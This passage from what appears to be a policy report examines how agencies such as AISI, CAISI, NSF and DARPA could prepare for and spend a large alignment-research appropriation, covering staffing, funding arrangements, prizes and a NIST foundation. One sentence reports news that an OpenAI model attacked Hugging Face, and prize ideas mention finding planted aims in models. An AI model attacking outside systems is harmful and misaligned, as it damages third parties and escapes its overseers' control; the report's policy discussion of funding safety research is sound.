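Of the four bodies, AISI could start with the most managers who know the subject, so its first constraint is the supply of proposals. A fund of $500 million, or about £370 million, would be about one and a half times the £240 million AISI received for four years and three times the extra £120 million promised in October. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, both part of the national research funder, led the selection for AISI's systemic safety grants and could do so again if a larger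 call brought in thousands of applications.

The figure of four managers for NSF is the least certain of these guesses. NSF could assign ten program officers immediately, but the table includes only those who can tell which proposals are about alignment.

DARPA could commit the whole $500 million most easily. IFP compares the $84 million annual cost of a fully equipped CAISI to a medium-sized DARPA project, and $500 million would pay for about six of those. Six program managers could probably sign the contracts within the usual time. The result in the table is lower because DARPA's contractors would have to find alignment researchers too, and larger contracts don't increase the number of researchers available.

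Larger awards would raise every figure in the table. The highest would be $300 million with awards of $1 million, and $450 million with awards of $1.5 million, the cap in AI Forge's first competition. So one round would still spend slightly less than $500 million, even with 300 good proposals, ten DARPA managers and awards two and a half times as large as AISI's. With 101 proposals, awards of $1.5 million would use only about $150 million.

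A legislature could not get around this by dividing the money among the four bodies and adding up their limits. The four could together oversee 380 awards with the managers they might assign at once, which is more than the generous estimate of 300 fundable proposals. The number of fundable proposals would therefore limit their combined awards to between $61 million and $180 million at AISI's average grant size. Four separate calls would reach a few more people than one, since the bodies have different rules on who may apply. But many of the best teams would submit the same idea to several funders, and each agency would count them among its own good applicants.

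## What could be arranged before the money arrives?

An agency can do much of the slow work of starting an alignment program before it has much money. It can write a call for proposals, collect responses, agree on terms with partners and choose its managers. Congress can decide in advance how long the money will remain available and whether some of it may pay for staff. The table lists nine possible arrangements.

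| Arrangement | Problem it eases | Main cost | Who can enact it | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money that lasts several years | Rushed awards | Less pressure to start, and a risk that Congress takes unspent money back | Congress | NSF's main research account |
| A budget that rises in steps | Too few managers and proposals at the start | Slower results | Congress or the UK Treasury | AISI's budget, which ministers set for four years and then raised |
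| Faster hiring and higher pay | Too few managers | About $350,000 a year per person | Congress, or agencies using powers they already have | DARPA |
| Staff on loan from universities | Too few managers | Turnover and conflicts of interest | Agency heads | NSF's rotators |
| A standing call for proposals | Too few proposals ready to fund | Reviewers' time and a small fund to attract applicants | Agencies | DARPA's Defense Sciences Office |
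| Co-funding between agencies | Missing expertise or no grants office | Long negotiations | Agencies, within their legal powers | AI Forge |
| Re-granting through a nonprofit | Paperwork and deadlines | A fee and weaker public control | Agencies | Riverside Research, which runs AI Forge's competition |
| Prizes | Too few managers | Teams have to pay their own costs first | Agencies | DARPA's races for driverless vehicles |
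| Shared computing | Experiments that universities can't afford | Machines that may stand idle | NSF and Congress | The National AI Research Resource |

### More time to spend

Congress can give an agency more time to commit its money by adding a few words to an appropriation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft commerce, justice and science bill for 2027 would give the Census Bureau until 30 September 2028 to commit $1.6 billion, and would set no deadline for $94 million for the office that controls sensitive exports. Another of the committee's bills would keep money for PEPFAR, the US program against HIV abroad, available for five years, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026).

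An agency with $500 million could fund about 833 projects at $600,000 each. If it could find 300 new good proposals every year, it could spread the awards over three annual rounds instead of funding hundreds of weak proposals in the first. Because three-year projects would overlap, the agency would eventually need about 42 managers with 20 projects each.

Money that stays available for longer is also easier for Congress to take back. In fiscal year 2024, Congress canceled $100 million that it had previously given to the Technology Modernization Fund, according to MeriTalk.

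A budget could also rise in steps, for example $50 million in the first year, then $100 million, $150 million and $200 million. The agency would then need about four managers at first, 13 in the second year and 25 in the third, which would give it time to recruit. Congress could promise the later steps through advance appropriations, though a later Congress could cancel them.

Senate appropriators recently moved nearly $69 billion in defense spending that the administration had sought as one-time funding into the annual budget, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defense subcommittee, called deterrence "a project bigger than one-time surges of cash". Annual funding isn't guaranteed either, since Congress has to renew it every year.

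### Managers and their salaries

The simplest way to get managers is to fund them in the same act as the grants. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft does this for the Economic Development Administration, which makes grants to local communities. The draft provides $358 million for assistance and a separate $67 million for administration, which can include monitoring projects. That is 19 cents for every dollar of new assistance, although the staff also oversee older grants. Ten managers for a $100 million alignment fund would cost 3.5 cents per dollar.

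Hiring powers would help too. The Future of AI Innovation Act would extend through 2035 NIST's special authority to hire technical experts, according to Congress.wiki (2026). Four senators from both parties introduced the bill in February 2026. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version in 2024. That version did not become law.

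An agency can borrow a professor from a university without new legislation. It could negotiate several such arrangements in advance, with each university agreeing to release a named person within a month of an appropriation. The main difficulty is that a borrowed professor may have to judge proposals from close colleagues, or from the university that will employ them again in two years. The Senate bill would require audits of temporary fellows, so its sponsors evidently see a risk.

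### Proposals in stock

A standing call would let an agency build up a backlog of proposals like the one that helped NSF and NIH spend their stimulus money in 2009. Researchers could send in short proposals at any time. Twice a year, reviewers would assess full versions of the best ones, and the agency would fund a few and keep a ranked list of the other good ones. When a large appropriation arrived, a program manager could ask the teams on the list to confirm their staff and costs, then start signing awards.

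The list of proposals would go out of date. If a third of the teams lost interest or found other funding each year, 67 of 100 proposals would remain after one year and 44 after two. Alignment questions also change as models improve, so some of the remaining proposals would need rewriting. And few good researchers would apply if the agency had no money to award. A pilot fund of $10 million a year would pay for about 16 awards of $600,000, which might be enough to make applying worthwhile.

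NSF would have to make an exception to its plan to publish fewer calls. AISI could start sooner because it could invite its 41 unsuccessful finalists to update their proposals.

### Using another organization's office

Co-funding works best if agencies sign the agreement early. NSF's negotiation with Open Philanthropy took a year, and a similar delay after an incident would use up most of the time available to spend a one-year appropriation. CAISI and NSF could agree now that CAISI's experts would help write a call for alignment research proposals and suggest reviewers, while NSF would run the competition and make the awards.

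The Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill, would have NIST, NSF and the Energy Department coordinate a program of AI test facilities, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. These facilities could be useful for alignment experiments, though the bill does not reserve them for that.

Re-granting can be even quicker. An agency signs one large award with a nonprofit, which then chooses the projects and pays the teams. The whole sum counts as committed when the agency signs, so the nonprofit doesn't have to rush its choice of research to meet the deadline. The danger is that the money would look fully allocated in the agency's accounts before anyone had chosen a project.

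A nonprofit can also pay more than the federal scale, but it has to find the same scarce experts. An 8% fee on a $100 million fund would be $8 million, more than twice the cost of ten federal managers. The agency should settle the fee, the rules on conflicts of interest and the right to inspect records before it has a deadline to meet.

### Prizes and shared computing

A prize leaves much of the work of choosing projects to the contestants, so the agency doesn't have to decide beforehand which approach will succeed. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a stretch of the Mojave Desert, but none finished. The following year five vehicles completed a similar course, and a team from Stanford won $2 million.

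An alignment prize could reward the team that finds the most planted aims in a set of models. Open questions are harder to turn into a contest. Teams would have to pay for their experiments before winning anything, so a prize without free computing would favor companies. The Senate bill would create a prize program called Federal Grand Challenges, but MeriTalk describes its purpose as combining AI with other new technologies, such as quantum computing.

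Shared computing would make prizes and ordinary grants more open to university teams. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to put the National AI Research Resource into law, according to Roll Call. Representative Jay Obernolte, its sponsor, fears that otherwise only large companies will be able to do advanced AI research. An agency could prepare by negotiating an option to buy more computing at a fixed price, so it would not pay for idle machines.

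These arrangements do little to increase the number of people who can lead a project. The committee also approved a bill that would require NSF to support training for people who build trustworthy AI systems, and that training might eventually help.

### A foundation for NIST

The EPIC Act would create a nonprofit called the Foundation for Standards and Metrology (metrology is the science of measurement) to support NIST. The foundation would resemble those that support NIH and the Energy Department, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (2024). IFP thinks the foundation could pay for large fellowship programs and partnerships that CAISI is poorly placed to run itself.

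The Senate text of the *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would allow the foundation to accept private gifts and support research on measurement, benchmarks and standards. The foundation could also give NIST's associates fellowships, grants, housing and health insurance. It could therefore help CAISI attract visiting researchers, or act as the nonprofit in a re-granting arrangement. Its mission would easily cover a benchmark that tests models for hidden aims, but might not cover theoretical work on how models acquire goals.

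The foundation would get little public money. NIST could give it between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2582 (119th) Bill Overview*. The higher figure would pay for only three or four people at IFP's rate. The foundation would have to raise most of its budget from donors, and its first strategic plan would have to explain how it would support itself within five years.

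AI companies would be obvious donors, but CAISI tests their models. As safeguards, the bill would bar Commerce Department employees from the board's 11 voting seats, require annual audits that list every donor and any conditions on a gift, and have GAO evaluate the foundation within five years. The board would still decide how far donors may direct the use of their money. A company could perhaps pay for research on jailbreaks and exclude research on deception, and the public would learn of the condition only afterward.

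Congress has moved slowly on the EPIC Act. Members introduced it in both chambers on 1 April 2025. As of late May 2026, AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* listed no further action in the House. The Senate version was still in the Commerce Committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1235 (119th) Bill Overview*.

An earlier version of the bill got further, winning the House Science Committee's approval by voice vote in 2024, according to the committee's Democrats. The current bill, like the one to make CAISI permanent, will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The foundation would need time to appoint a board and find donors, so it would be of little use if Congress created it only after an incident.

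### Money inside the Commerce Department

IFP names three sources that the administration could use if Congress does not act:

1. IFP's figures imply that NIST's leaders have discretion over about $770 million in the institute's main research account. The $84 million version of CAISI would take about 11% of that. IFP suggests drawing on the AI work of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which overlaps with CAISI's.
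2. The Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund pays for one-time investments and temporary increases in capacity. It could buy computers or software for handling proposals, but it would be a poor way to pay permanent managers.
3. Other agencies can buy tests from CAISI under the Economy Act. CAISI would gain money and experience, but its staff would spend their time on the customer's questions.

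These sources are better suited to expanding CAISI's existing work than to starting a grant program, which would need congressional approval under the 2026 spending deal. The Technology Modernization Fund, which has lent CAISI $10 million, is unlikely to provide much more. House and Senate proposals would each give the whole fund only $5 million in 2027, according to MeriTalk.

The White House could also ask Congress for $84 million in its budget request for fiscal year 2028, as IFP recommends. Even if Congress acted promptly, the money would not be available until October 2027.

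### Staff first or money first?

People who want a well-run program disagree about what to build first. Some think an agency should have managers and a plan before it gets a large budget. The best evidence for this is NASA's asteroid program, where auditors found one official handling 64 awards without a strategic plan. AISI is a more encouraging example, since it had a large technical staff before it opened its alignment fund and finished the competition in under seven months.

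The opposing view is that agencies seldom get the staff until they have received both money and an embarrassing audit. NASA created its larger asteroid office only after it had received both. CAISI's experience also supports this view. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. In July, White House science director Michael Kratsios told Congress that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. At the same hearing, Obernolte cited that week's news that an OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face as a reason to hurry. Yet in late November, CAISI's appropriation was still $10 million a year.

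The NASA and AISI examples are both inconclusive. NASA's audit led to a new office, but nine years later that office still had too few permanent staff, so a large budget and public criticism do not reliably produce adequate staffing. AISI could hire early because ministers were willing to pay for a research institute, but Congress has been less generous to CAISI.

Researchers could compare public research programs whose budgets at least doubled within two years. They would record when each program hired its managers, and ask outside experts to grade a sample of awards without knowing which program made them. They should also count the agencies that asked for managers in advance and never got them. If early hiring led to much better awards, and most agencies that asked for staff got them, the case for hiring managers before the money arrives would be strong. If most such requests failed, supporters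 of alignment research would do better to accept the money when it came and insist that it come with staff.

Congress could combine the two approaches in one act that releases a small first sum for managers and a pilot, and the rest a year later. The second payment should come on a set date, regardless of how many people the agency has hired. Otherwise, an administration that disliked the program could block the payment by leaving posts empty.

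Congress could also require a plan without paying for a larger staff. Agencies covered by the Senate's health, labor and education bill must file an operating plan within 45 days of its enactment, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. A similar rule for alignment funding would make officials report early how many managers they had and what their first call for proposals would cover.

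### If no large appropriation comes

Money spent on preparing could be wasted if Congress never appropriates a large sum. A rough test is to divide the cost of preparing by the value of the extra research it would make possible. The result is the lowest probability of a large appropriation at which preparing is worthwhile.

Suppose CAISI hired eight managers in addition to the two it could spare from testing. The eight hires would cost $2.8 million a year, or $11.2 million over four years. If the field had 101 fundable proposals, the larger team could oversee $61 million in awards instead of $24 million, a gain of $37 million. Hiring would make sense if the chance of a large appropriation during those years were above 30% (11.2 ÷ 37). With 300 fundable proposals, the gain would be $96 million, and the chance would only have to be above about 12%.

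This assumes that money without a competent manager would buy nothing useful, which makes preparation look better than it is. But it also assumes that the managers' work is worth nothing until the appropriation arrives, although they could be running a pilot or helping NSF choose projects before then.

The same test leads to a different conclusion for AISI, which already has enough managers for 101 proposals. Hiring more would add nothing, so AISI should spend any preparation money on attracting better proposals and training people to lead projects.

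### Could foundations and companies spend it faster?

Private funders can move faster. In April 2020 Fast Grants, a private program for research on the coronavirus, promised applicants a decision within 48 hours. NSF took at least four months after the deadline in each of its three recent competitions. A foundation also doesn't have to wait for Congress to pass a budget.

That speed would be hard to maintain with a much larger sum. The few dozen people who choose AI safety grants for private funders already say they lack time to assess promising ideas, and another $500 million would not give them more. OpenAI's donation to AISI's fund reached good projects quickly, largely because AISI's reviewers had already assessed them. A public agency with a stock of reviewed proposals could gain some of that speed.

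Companies have the closest access to new models, so they can start some experiments immediately. They also have reasons to avoid research that would embarrass them or delay a product. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Foundations have no products to protect, but researchers depend heavily on one foundation, Coefficient Giving. A public fund would give researchers somewhere else to apply if Coefficient Giving rejected their ideas.

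The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its reports, so public money does not guarantee independence. Accountability is a stronger argument for public money. NASA's inspector general, for example, could examine a doubtful $6.5 million award, question the official who made it and publish the answers. People outside a private foundation usually cannot investigate its grants this way.

Foundations can move faster than an agency, so they could pay for pilot projects and fellowships in the months before the first public awards. An agency could agree in advance to consider the best teams they fund for longer grants, giving those teams a reason to stay together.
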